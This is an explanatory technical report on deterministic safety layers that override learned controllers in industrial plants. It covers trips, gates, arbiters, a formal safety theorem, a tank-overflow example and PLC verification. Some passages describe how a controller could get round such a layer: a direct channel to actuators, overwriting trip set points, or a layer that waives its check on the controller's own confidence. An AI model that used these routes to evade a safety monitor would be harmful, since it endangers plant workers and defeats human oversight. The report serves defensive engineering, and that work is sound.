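# Safety-dominance rules for learned controllers in industrial systems: what a deterministic override can and cannot guarantee

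## What is a safety-dominance rule, and why would a plant use one?

A safety-dominance rule is a design requirement for machinery run by a controller that nobody has proved safe. It gives a separate, much simpler component final authority over the machinery. If that component finds that the plant, or the command about to reach it, is outside set limits, it blocks the controller's command and sends its own to the valves, motors or brakes. Engineers have built nuclear reactors and chemical works along these lines for more than half a century. The idea matters again because companies want to use neural networks and other trained software to control physical processes, but have no generally accepted way to show that such software is safe by itself.

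### The control loop, and what training adds to it

In industrial control, the "plant" is whatever is being controlled, from a refinery to a single machine. Control runs in a loop. A sensor measures something about the plant, such as a temperature or the position of a robot's arm. A controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again.

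One example is the control loop on a batch reactor, a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. The sensor is a thermometer in the tank, and the actuator is a valve that lets cooling water into a jacket around it. A conventional controller uses a few lines of arithmetic to open the valve wider the further the temperature rises above target and the longer it stays there. An engineer can read those lines and work out how the loop will behave near the conditions the controller was tuned for.

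A learned controller replaces the arithmetic of a conventional controller with a trained policy. The policy may be a neural network fitted to records of past operation, a language model, or the product of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, usually in simulation. The attraction is performance. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, accepts that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complex, nonlinear systems, but warns that these controllers may become unstable and cause crashes. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues that most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and cannot compensate when material quality drifts or a person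 walks into the workspace, whereas a robot with learned behaviour can react. In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025), a design for wheeled robots, the neural controller is more precise than the conventional controller that backs it up, but copes much less well with disturbances.

### Why testing the network has not been enough

It is hard to test or verify a learned controller well enough to let it run unsupervised, partly because it lacks the written specification that a conventional component is checked against. As the National Academies point out, the training data serve as the specification instead, and nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Between the data points, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs will produce similar responses.

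Formal verification would close that gap by proving that the outputs stay within bounds for every input in some class. Existing proofs cover only narrow classes of input, and the methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers rely on testing instead. Tests sample only the cases that someone thought to include. Statistical training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by sacrificing performance on rare cases, which are where it matters most that a hazardous plant's controller is right. Some assumptions behind the test results cannot be checked before deployment, in particular the assumption that the data vary in all the ways that the world will. The National Academies concluded that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards.

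Much of that evidence comes from computer vision, and not all of it applies to control. A small network that reads six measurements and sets one valve is far easier to verify than one that reads camera images. But a proof about the small network holds only for one fixed set of weights and one mathematical model of the plant, so retraining the network means redoing the proof.

Testing can also take too long to show that a learned controller is safe enough. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does not let a plant claim a rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one every eleven years. A run of n failure-free hours shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n per hour. To support HSE's figure, a company would therefore need to run the controller without failure for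 300,000 hours, or 34 years, under conditions like those of real service. Running it in ten identical plants would cut that to about three and a half years. A simulator would be faster still, but the claim would then depend on how well the simulator matches the plant. For the best protective systems, HSE accepts claims as low as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, which no practical amount of testing could support.

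### Control on one side, protection on the other

The process industries used fallible controllers long before learned ones existed, and they handled the risk by not relying on the ordinary control system for safety. HSE tells risk assessors to treat a control system failure as part of how an accident begins, and to give the control system no credit as a defence. HSE says control systems exist mainly for economic reasons and keep the process within its normal operating limits. A separate protection system monitors for excursions past the safe operating limits, which lie further out.

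A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit and actuators that together carry out one or more safety functions. The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* use the term "safety instrumented function" only for functions that reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten.

Protection systems have long used two devices, trips and interlocks. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a set point and drives the plant to a safe state. An interlock stops an operator or the control system from taking a control action that could start a hazard. According to HSE, an interlock releases by itself once the blocked action is no longer dangerous, while a trip should stay in force until somebody resets it, unless the designer can justify otherwise.

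A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard cannot develop further. Reaching it may only require cutting the power or closing a valve, but it can also require continued work, such as emergency cooling, which depends on pumps and electricity. A plant may also have no single safe state. In *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of an isolation valve on a reactor's auxiliary feedwater line that has to be open in some emergencies and closed in others.

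Margetts (1987) described the practice for batch reactors. While operators charge or empty the tank, any failure means abandoning the sequence and setting the valves to their safe positions. Once the reaction is under way, instruments monitor temperature, pressure and level. At a preset limit an alarm prompts the operator to step in, and past the safe limit the reaction must stop. The right response therefore depends on the stage of the batch, and also on measuring the right variable. If the blades fall off the stirrer, the shaft still turns, but cooling gets worse and the reaction can run away, so HSE recommends measuring the stirrer's torque rather than its speed.

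Engineers call this arrangement layers of protection, and they multiply the layers' failure probabilities. Suppose the reactor's control system fails dangerously once in 11 years, the best figure HSE allows. HSE's typical value for an operator responding to an alarm is one missed response in ten, so both layers would fail together about once in 110 years. Adding a trip that fails one time in a hundred when it has to act reduces that to about once in 11,000 years. Relief valves and containment walls are further layers. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and an alarm and a trip that share a thermometer will both fail if it does.

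In 1971, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the American nuclear regulator, made independence between control and protection systems a legal requirement. Its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* required enough separation that if any single control component failed, a fully adequate protection system would remain. The criteria also required protection systems to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if they lost power or were disconnected.

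Chemical works were just as wary of new technology in protection systems. Brazendale (1995) recalled that refineries had used computers for many years but, out of concern for their reliability, had until recently kept them out of direct safety roles, which were filled by relief valves, vents and electrical relays. Computers took on these roles as experience and written good practice accumulated. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) described drafts of the two international standards that now govern the field. Learned controllers are now at about the stage computers were at then. HSE's guidance still classes any "learning system for direct process control" as novel and calls for a risk assessment that reflects this.

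### The rule, and two places to apply it

Under a safety-dominance rule, whenever the safety layer's trip condition holds, the actuators receive the safety layer's command, whatever the learned controller proposes. The safety layer is the deterministic component that checks the trip condition. When the condition holds, the safety layer takes over and applies its fallback, which is either an action or a simple controller.

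The rule appeals to plant owners because nobody has to show that the network is right, only that a much smaller component is right and that its commands override the network's. *GURU* (2026), a design study that includes a control scheme for nuclear reactors, builds its safety case on this split. It reports the learned model's accuracy separately from the system's compliance with hard limits, since a controller that is accurate on average can still propose an action that ought to be blocked. The owner keeps most of the performance but has to accept interruptions. When Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios of a robot arm working near a person, each protective measure raised the share of runs that ended safely, but the measures sometimes stepped in when the learned controller would have finished the job without harm.

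A safety layer can test the state of the plant or the proposed action. This report calls the first kind a trip, as the process industries do, and the second a gate. A gate is a traditional interlock applied to software, usually with a prediction added.

Suppose the batch reactor is at 80 °C with a safe limit of 95 °C, and the learned controller proposes to shut the cooling valve almost completely. A trip does nothing until the temperature crosses its set point, which the designer must have put low enough for the cooling to catch up before the reactor reaches 95 °C. A gate checks the proposed command against a model of the reactor's heat balance. The model predicts that the temperature would pass the limit, so the gate blocks the command before the valve moves.

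The gate acts earlier than a trip, but it needs an accurate model of the plant, whereas a trip needs only a measurement and a margin. A trip also covers hazards that no command caused. If the stirrer breaks, the learned controller may still be proposing sensible valve positions, so a gate that checks only for dangerous proposals would not intervene. Operators of a process like this one would want both.

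Current designs for learned controllers use each kind. The reactor scheme in *GURU* has a gate. A physics model scores every proposed movement of the control drums, which regulate the chain reaction, and the design calls for blocking any movement that would push reactivity or temperature past a hard limit. The gate is still a research target and has not run on a reactor. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) uses the other kind for heavy mobile machinery. One layer monitors how well the machine is tracking its commands. When the error passes a threshold, that layer disables the neural controller and hands over to a conventional one, so the fallback need not be a full stop. Another layer shuts the whole machine down if a disturbance is more than either controller can handle.

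### What "deterministic" means

A deterministic component gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same internal state. The NRC staff's draft guide *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) similarly asks for behaviour that is predictable and repeatable. A deterministic output can still be wrong. If a technician sets the reactor's trip to 150 °C when the design called for 95 °C, the trip will fail to act at 95 °C every time.

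The important difference between a safety layer and a learned controller is that the safety layer can be small enough for people to write down what it should do and check that it does it. Both can be deterministic. For example, a neural network with frozen weights and no random sampling is deterministic. Determinism helps with checking the safety layer because a layer that passed a test will pass it again under the same conditions.

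### One idea under many names

"Safety dominance" has no settled definition in the literature, and most engineers who build such systems use other terms, including "override authority" and "interlock priority". The clearest early statement of the rule for digital systems is in the NRC's 2007 guidance, under which any safety-related command that puts equipment into its safe state "must override all other commands". A priority module enforces this ranking by receiving competing commands for a piece of equipment, such as a pump, and passing on the highest-ranked one. The NRC incorporated the guidance into a permanent regulatory guide in July 2023, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*.

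Research on learned controllers has produced more names for similar designs. Fraunhofer IKS calls its version an AI Safety Envelope. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) places its design in a tradition that includes shielding and predictive safety filters. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, lists a "safety semaphore" that lets an action through only when confidence exceeds a threshold. These terms are related but not interchangeable. For instance, a semaphore that relied on the learned model's own confidence would leave part of the decision to the component being supervised.

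*Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026), a July talk from the nuclear company Transmutex at the SLAC laboratory in California, describes the whole design. It draws on work at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and at nuclear fuel-cycle facilities. A deterministic safety layer keeps "exclusive enforcement authority", and the model deliberately runs much more slowly than the machine can react. A simulator tests every proposed action before anyone sees it, and the safety layer must then explicitly approve the command before it can go to the plant. Control moves from advisory to supervised to autonomous only as evidence builds up. The abstract gives no measurements, so it is evidence of what practitioners now think they need, not of how well the design works.

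A green-light rule is stricter than an override. Under an override, a command goes through unless the safety layer blocks it, so if the safety layer loses power, all the learned controller's commands go through. Under a green-light rule, a command goes through only if the safety layer approves it, so the same power failure stops every new command. That is the better default for a machine that can wait, but a batch reactor in mid-reaction can't. If new commands stop while the cooling valve is nearly shut, the tank keeps heating, and something still has to open the valve.

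## How can the rule be stated as a formal property?

The rule fits in a single formula. Time advances in steps, one for each cycle of the control loop. At each step the plant has a state x, a list of the numbers that determine what it can do next, such as levels, temperatures and valve positions. The learned controller sends a proposed action p. The safety layer evaluates its trip condition T(x, p), which is either true or false, and has a fallback b(x) ready. The executed action u is the command that reaches the actuators. An arbiter, the part of the safety layer that chooses between the two commands, follows the rule if

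u = b(x) when T(x, p) is true, and u = p when T(x, p) is false.

Engineers who verify software often write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "at every step", and the arrow means "implies":

□ ( T(x, p) → u = b(x) )

In words, it is always the case that if the trip condition holds, the executed action is the fallback's.

The case formula is stronger than the temporal formula because it also requires the arbiter to pass the proposal on unchanged when there is no trip. The temporal formula requires nothing while T is false, so an arbiter that permanently ignored the learned controller would satisfy it. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, call the additional requirement transparency, meaning that a monitor must not alter behaviour that was already correct. Safety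 does not depend on transparency, but without it the owner may get no benefit from the learned controller.

### Four claims that sound like one

An engineer who says that a plant's safety layer "always wins" could mean any of four things.

Precedence means that when the trip condition holds, the arbiter outputs the fallback. This property concerns only the arbiter, so someone can check it by reading or testing that one small component.

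No bypass means that the system is wired so that only the arbiter's output reaches the actuators. Perfect precedence in the arbiter guarantees nothing if the learned controller also has a network connection to the valve. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines precedence and no bypass in one assumption. The executed action is the controller's proposal if it lies in the admissible set and the fallback otherwise, and the controller has no other channel to the actuator. If the controller could write to the actuator directly in one step out of a hundred, the risk would be at least a hundredth of the rate at which the controller picks unsafe actions, and nothing limits that rate.

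Independence means that the learned controller cannot influence the standard by which the safety layer judges its actions. Given the same measurements, the layer should accept the same set of actions and hold the same fallback ready, whichever controller is running. The layer still has to read each proposed action to judge it. Wan and colleagues relax the requirement in one way, by letting the controller's suggestions shrink the set of accepted actions, since the remaining actions are still safe. If the layer waives its check when the controller reports high confidence, the controller can in effect bypass it.

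The last claim is a bound on reaction time, requiring the fallback to take effect in the plant within some number of seconds of the trip condition becoming true. The case formula omits this bound because it treats the change of command as instantaneous. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) includes one in its example of a nuclear reactor, where the software must issue a shutdown command within a set interval after a sensor passes its threshold.

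Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, if the learned controller can overwrite the trip's set point, the arbiter may still apply the trip condition correctly, have sole control of the valve and act on time. But the trip is no longer independent of the learned controller, so the protection is lost.

### Precedence without safety

None of the four claims refers to the safe set, so satisfying all four does not make a plant safe. The temporal formula only constrains steps at which the layer trips, so a trip condition that is never true satisfies it at every step. The formula also allows a fallback that makes matters worse, such as closing the cooling valve on an overheating batch reactor, and a trip that acts correctly but too late.

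Traffic lights provide a real case of a limit that is too weak. Ammann describes a hardware device, separate from the light's controller, that forces the lights into a flashing safe state if it detects conflicting signals or too short a delay between them. At every junction, the device requires the yellow and all-red periods to total at least 2.6 seconds. But a traffic engineer may have specified four seconds of yellow and two of all-red for a particular junction. Although the device has complete authority over the lights, it does not intervene if a faulty controller allows only five seconds in total, which is unsafe at that junction.

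### The theorem that does imply safety

Safety follows once the trip condition and the fallback are tied to the plant's behaviour. Let the next state be x′ = f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance, such as a change in feed pressure, that can take any value in a known range. Let S be the safe set, and let R be the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback keeps the plant in S from then on for any disturbances in that range.

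By this definition, R lies inside S, because "from then on" includes the present. Also, if the plant is in R and the layer applies the fallback, the next state is in R. Otherwise the fallback could not keep the plant safe from that next state, and the plant would not have been in R to begin with.

**Theorem.** Suppose that

1. the plant starts in R;
2. in every state x in R, the layer admits a proposal p only if f(x, p, w) lies in R for every possible disturbance w;
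3. the executed action is always either an admitted proposal or the fallback b(x).

Then the plant stays in the safe set at every step, for every learned controller.

**Proof.** The argument is by induction on the number of steps. At step 0 the plant is in R by assumption. Suppose it is in R at step t. If the layer admits the proposal, the state at step t + 1 is in R by the condition on admission. If the layer rejects the proposal, it applies the fallback, and the state at step t + 1 is in R because the fallback never leads out of R. So the plant is in R at step t + 1 in either case, and hence at every step. Since R lies inside S, the plant is always safe. ∎

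The only fact about the proposal that the proof uses is whether the layer admitted it. The proof therefore holds even if the learned controller is badly trained or hostile, or if its owner replaces it halfway through a run. The four claims correspond to parts of this property. Precedence and no bypass give the condition on executed actions. Independence lets the condition on admission hold for every controller. Reaction time is implicit in f and in the state, which must include anything in motion, such as a valve that is still closing.

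Researchers have published the result in several forms. The closest is in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025). They consider a plant with random behaviour and admit an action only if every state it could lead to lies in a set that some policy can keep the plant inside. The plant then stays in that set for any sequence of policies that a training algorithm produces, so the guarantee covers a controller that is still learning. Any such set is enough for safety, but they use the largest because it interferes least with the controller, which lets them also prove that the filter does not reduce eventual performance.

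*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) states the goal as an inclusion: every path that the protected system can take from its starting state must belong to the set of safe paths. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) writes it in a form that theorem-proving software can check:

Init → [ (Ctrl; Plant)* ] Safe

The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if the initial condition holds, then safety holds however often the controller acts and the plant responds. Proving this requires a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true after every cycle. In the proof above, the loop invariant is membership of R. The software version also covers the moments between samples, because the plant can run for any length of time up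 to a fixed maximum before the controller acts again. In the worked example, a learned controller may optimise a train's speed, energy efficiency and comfort, and the shield overrides acceleration whenever too little authorised track remains for the train to stop.

The theorem's condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Wan and colleagues note of their statistical version that executing an action outside the certified set need not cause a violation. The theorem also guarantees nothing about production, since a layer that rejected every proposal would satisfy it.

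### A tank that must not overflow

In this example, a tank overflows at 3.00 m, and its level rises by at most 0.02 m per second. The safety layer reads the level once a second, and its fallback is to close the inlet valve, which takes 5 seconds. We cautiously assume that liquid enters at the full rate until the valve is completely shut.

An obvious design would trip at 3.00 m. In the worst case, one reading comes just before the level reaches that height, and the next comes a second later at 3.02 m. The valve then takes 5 seconds to close, during which the level rises another 0.10 m to 3.12 m. The tank overflows, although the layer applied the rule correctly at every step.

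The trip has to come early enough to cover both delays:

trip level = 3.00 − 0.02 × (1 + 5) = 2.88 m

With the trip at 2.88 m, the worst case is a reading just below 2.88 m, then one just below 2.90 m, then another 0.10 m of filling, so the level stops just short of 3.00 m.

The theorem holds for every learned controller. Let h be the level and k the number of seconds the valve still needs to shut. k is 5 while the learned controller is in charge and counts down to zero once the fallback starts. A state is recoverable if h + 0.02k is at most 3.00, which for an open valve means a level of 2.90 m or less. Below 2.88 m, no command can raise the level above 2.90 m within one second, so the layer can safely admit every proposal. At 2.88 m or above, the fallback starts closing the valve. Each second then adds at most 0.02 m to h and takes one second off k, so h + 0.02k never increases and the tank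 cannot overflow, even if the controller always demands a fully open valve.

The trip point therefore lies one sampling interval inside the edge of the recoverable set, because the layer cannot detect what happens between readings.

Sensor error lowers the trip point further. If the sensor can read up to 0.03 m too low, a reading of 2.85 m may mean a true level of 2.88 m, so the layer has to trip at a reading of 2.85 m. If the sensor instead reads 0.03 m too high, the layer trips at a true level of 2.82 m. The owner may lose up to 0.18 m of usable height to make the guarantee hold.

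The result depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If wear has slowed the valve to 8 seconds, the level can reach 3.06 m even with a perfect sensor and a trip at 2.88 m. If tests instead showed that the flow falls steadily to zero as the valve closes, the level would rise only 0.05 m during closing, and the trip could be raised to 2.93 m with a perfect sensor.

Tank operators already do this arithmetic. The American Petroleum Institute's overfill standard, API 2350, requires an alarm at a "high-high" level below the overflow point. APG Sensors' *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms* defines the response time as the time the liquid takes to rise from the high-high level to the overflow point. In this example, the response time is 6 seconds, which suits an automatic valve. If a person needed a minute to stop the flow, the alarm would have to be 1.20 m below the overflow point.

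### Four kinds of arbiter

The case formula does not specify how the trip condition uses the proposal or what the layer sends instead. To compare the main designs, suppose a pump feeds the same tank through the shut-off valve. The learned controller sets the pump's speed p from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). The pump responds at once, and the level rises by 0.02p metres each second. The fallback is still to shut the valve, and the margin for its 5-second closure remains in case the pump fails to follow a command. The level is now 2.89 m, so the plant is recoverable but only 0.01 m from the edge of the recoverable region.

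A **priority switch** looks only at the state:

u = b(x) if T(x), otherwise u = p

With a trip at 2.88 m, the switch has already acted and the valve is closing, however small the controller's proposed action. Designers often add a latch, a memory that keeps the fallback in force after the trip condition clears. The theorem still holds with a latch, because the fallback keeps the plant in R for as long as it runs. The heavy-machinery design in *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* latches its handover to the conventional controller in this way.

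An **action gate** tests the proposal against the admissible set A(x):

u = p if p is in A(x), otherwise u = b(x)

When the level is 2.89 m, a proposed speed of 0.4 would raise it to 2.898 m in the next second, so the gate accepts that speed. A speed of 0.8 would raise it to 2.906 m, which is outside the recoverable set, so the gate shuts the valve instead.

*BALLAST* (2026) applies a gate to a learning agent that defends an industrial control system by repeatedly changing its configuration, so that attackers face a moving target. The gate uses a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant, to forecast how the plant will respond to each proposed change. It widens the forecast by a guard band and an error margin, and rejects the change if the result leaves the safe set. It also rejects any change that would take too long to install, so the admissible set includes a limit on delay.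 The fallback keeps the current configuration for one more interval, so a rejection means the agent misses a chance to reconfigure the system but does not disturb the process.

Commercial products use gates too. Siemens describes its *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* as checking every AI suggestion against machine state, interlocks, permissions and plant rules before anything can reach a programmable logic controller (PLC), the type of industrial computer that runs most factory equipment.

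A gate's decision may also depend on earlier events. For example, an operator might require that a stirrer has started before a feed valve opens. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) expresses such rules as finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as events occur. Adding the automaton's current state to x makes the rule depend only on the present value of x, so the case formula applies as before.

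A **selector** takes the smaller or larger of two numbers:

u = min(p, s(x)), or u = max(p, s(x))

Here s(x) is the most extreme value the layer allows. For the pump it is (2.90 − h)/0.02, limited to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.5 at a level of 2.89 m. At that level, the layer reduces a proposal of 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves a proposal of 0.4 unchanged. The maximum form suits a cooling valve, where the layer sets a minimum opening. A selector is simple and easy to check, but it works only where one direction is always safer. It could not protect the reactor feedwater valve, which has no single safe position.

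A **projection** replaces a rejected proposal with the nearest admissible one:

u = the action a in A(x) that minimises ‖a − p‖

With one pump, the projection gives the same result as the selector. The two differ when the learned controller sets several outputs at once. Suppose two pumps feed the tank and their speeds may add up to no more than 0.5. If the controller proposes 0.6 and 0.3, the nearest admissible pair is 0.4 and 0.1. Separate selectors that capped each pump at 0.25 would give 0.25 and 0.25, which is equally safe but further from the proposal. A projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. That problem has no solution if the admissible set is empty, so the layer still needs a separate fallback.

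| Arbiter | Executed at 2.89 m if the proposal is 0.8 | Executed at 2.89 m if the proposal is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority switch | Shut the valve | Shut the valve |
| Action gate | Shut the valve | Speed 0.4 |
| Selector | Speed 0.5 | Speed 0.4 |
| Projection | Speed 0.5 | Speed 0.4 |

With a projection, the replacement command depends on the proposal as well as the state, so the fallback becomes b(x, p) and the learned controller influences what the layer does even after it intervenes. This departs slightly from the original rule, but the theorem still holds because its proof requires only that the executed action keep the plant in R.

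### What a monitor can enforce at all

The tank's requirement has the form "this never happens". Operators also have requirements of a different form, such as "every batch eventually finishes". Computer scientists studying security software worked out which requirements a run-time monitor can enforce.

The basic result, from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), is that monitors which watch a program one step at a time and stop it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps taken so far, and once it stops a run, no later event can show that the run would have met the requirement. A requirement is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The level never exceeds 3.00 m" qualifies, because once the level has exceeded 3.00 m, no later event can make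 the run comply.

A liveness property is one that any finite run could still go on to satisfy. "The batch eventually finishes" is an example. However long the delay, the batch might still finish later, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. "The batch finishes within six hours" is permanently violated if the batch is still unfinished after six hours.

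Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, had earlier reached a similar view of safety kernels, which are small trusted components that control what the rest of the software can do. A kernel can guarantee that certain "faults of commission", or wrongful actions, will not occur. According to Ammann, Rushby's formal condition is that the safety requirement must hold after every possible sequence of operations, whether inside or outside the kernel. Ammann adds that the kernel must control all the variables in the requirement. A traffic-light kernel can prevent commands for two conflicting greens, but a short circuit can still light both lamps.

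For the same reason, some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop a program but not the clock, so halting the program does not prevent the violation. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's framework to overcome some of its limitations. For a plant, the important distinction is between events that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe.

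Industrial processes include many events that a layer can observe but not control. The tank's layer controls the command to the valve, but the level keeps rising until the valve has closed. At 2.95 m with the valve open, "the level never exceeds 3.00 m" is still a safety property and the plant has not yet violated it, but no layer can guarantee it any more. The recoverable set contains the states in which enforcement is still possible. Schneider's monitors do not need one, because they can always stop the program, and stopping always counts as compliance.

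The same difference affects how layers combine. Schneider's monitors can run side by side and enforce all their policies, since any of them can halt the program without breaking another's rule. Two safety layers on a plant, however, can have conflicting fallbacks, with one opening a valve to relieve pressure and the other closing it to contain a toxic gas. Their designers have to prove that the combination is safe, because separate proofs for each layer do not establish this.

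*Edit Automata* describes more capable monitors, which can stop a program, suppress its actions or insert actions of their own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that these monitors can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property, meaning one for which an endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far is valid. This class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

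The monitor withholds the program's actions while simulating them, then releases them once the whole sequence is valid. If the audit never comes, the actions never take effect outside the system. Some liveness properties still can't be enforced this way. For example, a program might always hold some resource open while it closes earlier ones. Every resource would eventually be closed, as the policy requires, but there might never be a moment when all of them are closed and the monitor could release the withheld actions.

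Withholding actions is of little use in a plant, because a layer cannot pretend to have opened a cooling valve, wait to see what the learned controller does next, and then open the valve retroactively. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on a monitor being able to feign any action, which is not possible for actions that need a response from outside or whose effect depends on when they happen.

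Insertion applies much better here, because sending a fallback means suppressing one command and inserting another. Lanotte and colleagues built monitors for PLCs that malware may have taken over. A monitor blocks incorrect commands and issues correct ones when the PLC fails to. They also proved that it introduces no deadlocks, which matters because a plant may need a command when the controller has none to send. The version in *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) can insert commands only at the end of a scan cycle, the PLC's loop of reading sensors, computing and sending commands. A designer would have to count that wait as part of the reaction time, just as the tank's trip level allows for the second between readings.

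These results also separate the four claims that "always wins" combines. Precedence is a safety property, and the arbiter enforces it by construction. A bound on reaction time is also a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot make a slow valve faster. The arbiter cannot guarantee that there is no bypass, because a command that takes another route never passes through it. Independence is a relation between what the layer does under one learned controller and what it would have done under another, not a property of a single run. Schneider showed that a monitor that sees only the actual run cannot enforce requirements of that kind. Engineers have to establish the last three claims from the design of the layer, its wiring and its valves before the plant starts up.

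## How is the safety layer verified and kept from being bypassed?

The theorem about the tank concerns a mathematical safety layer. In a real plant, the safety layer is a program that depends on a compiler, a processor and a technician who can change the settings. Computer security researchers faced a similar gap between theory and implementation in the 1970s, and the conditions they worked out closely fit an industrial safety layer.

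### Three conditions from computer security

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to steal secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. The monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

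In Anderson's list, "always invoked" corresponds to the no-bypass condition for a plant. "Tamper-proof" means that the learned controller cannot alter the layer's code, its set points or the memory that holds its measurements, which covers most of what independence requires. If the layer is "small enough", an engineer can establish its precedence by inspection or proof. The list does not include a bound on reaction time, because a file stays protected while a slow check runs, whereas a filling tank can overflow before the check finishes.

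Anderson used a Honeywell operating system as an example of failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had broken in repeatedly. Anderson added that little is learned when testers fail to break in, since they may have missed other flaws. This is the main argument for proving properties of a safety layer as well as attacking it.

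He also concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it has to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A learned controller cannot meet that standard, so no plant can safely exempt one. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar protection in robots run by large pretrained networks, with guardrails that engineers can verify independently and that nothing can bypass at execution time. It argues that training the network to behave safely provides no such boundary.

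### Checking the program

Many safety layers run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), which works in repeated scan cycles. In each cycle the program runs once, from top to bottom, on a frozen copy of the sensor readings. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) puts the typical cycle at 1 to 100 milliseconds.

A PLC sends its outputs only at the end of each cycle, so the order of the lines can determine which command takes precedence. If one line opens a valve and a later line closes it, the valve receives only the command to close. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two requirements govern the same output, and swapping two statements swaps their priority. If a fallback near the top of a program sets a valve, any later line that writes to the same valve therefore overrides it.

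Model checking can catch this kind of mistake. A model checker is software that examines every combination of inputs and stored values a program could encounter. It either confirms a stated property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. The checker needs a mathematical model of the program, and few PLC programmers have the expertise to write one by hand. *PLCverif* (2022) describes the tool of that name, which CERN, the particle physics laboratory, developed in 2019 to translate PLC programs into these models automatically.

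In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) used PLCverif on the system that keeps people away from the beam of CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron. The accelerator has 16 access zones with different doors and emergency handles, and the same program runs in each with different settings. One function, which reports whether the doors and handles are in a safe state, has about 5 × 10^555 combinations of inputs and settings, too many to test one by one. PLCverif proved the function's main requirement in 41 seconds because it works with logical formulas that each describe huge numbers of combinations.

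PLCverif found two counterexamples for a function that governs the switch between beam operation and human access. The first took 93 seconds to find, and the team traced it to a variable missing from the written specification. The second took 147 seconds and exposed an error in the program, which lacked some of the conditions for releasing an access key. The team corrected the program before the system went into service. Some other functions had too many variables for the tool to handle.

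Lopez-Miguel and colleagues later used PLCverif on a complete safety program for the access system at the German accelerator laboratory GSI. Separate teams wrote the requirements, wrote the program and verified it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that the most common discrepancy across CERN's projects was an incomplete requirement. In one simplified example, an operator could ask a system in manual mode to change to "auto" or "forced" mode, but nobody had specified what should happen if both requests arrived together. A program can satisfy a requirement like that and still break the safety-dominance rule, because the requirement doesn't specify which command takes priority.

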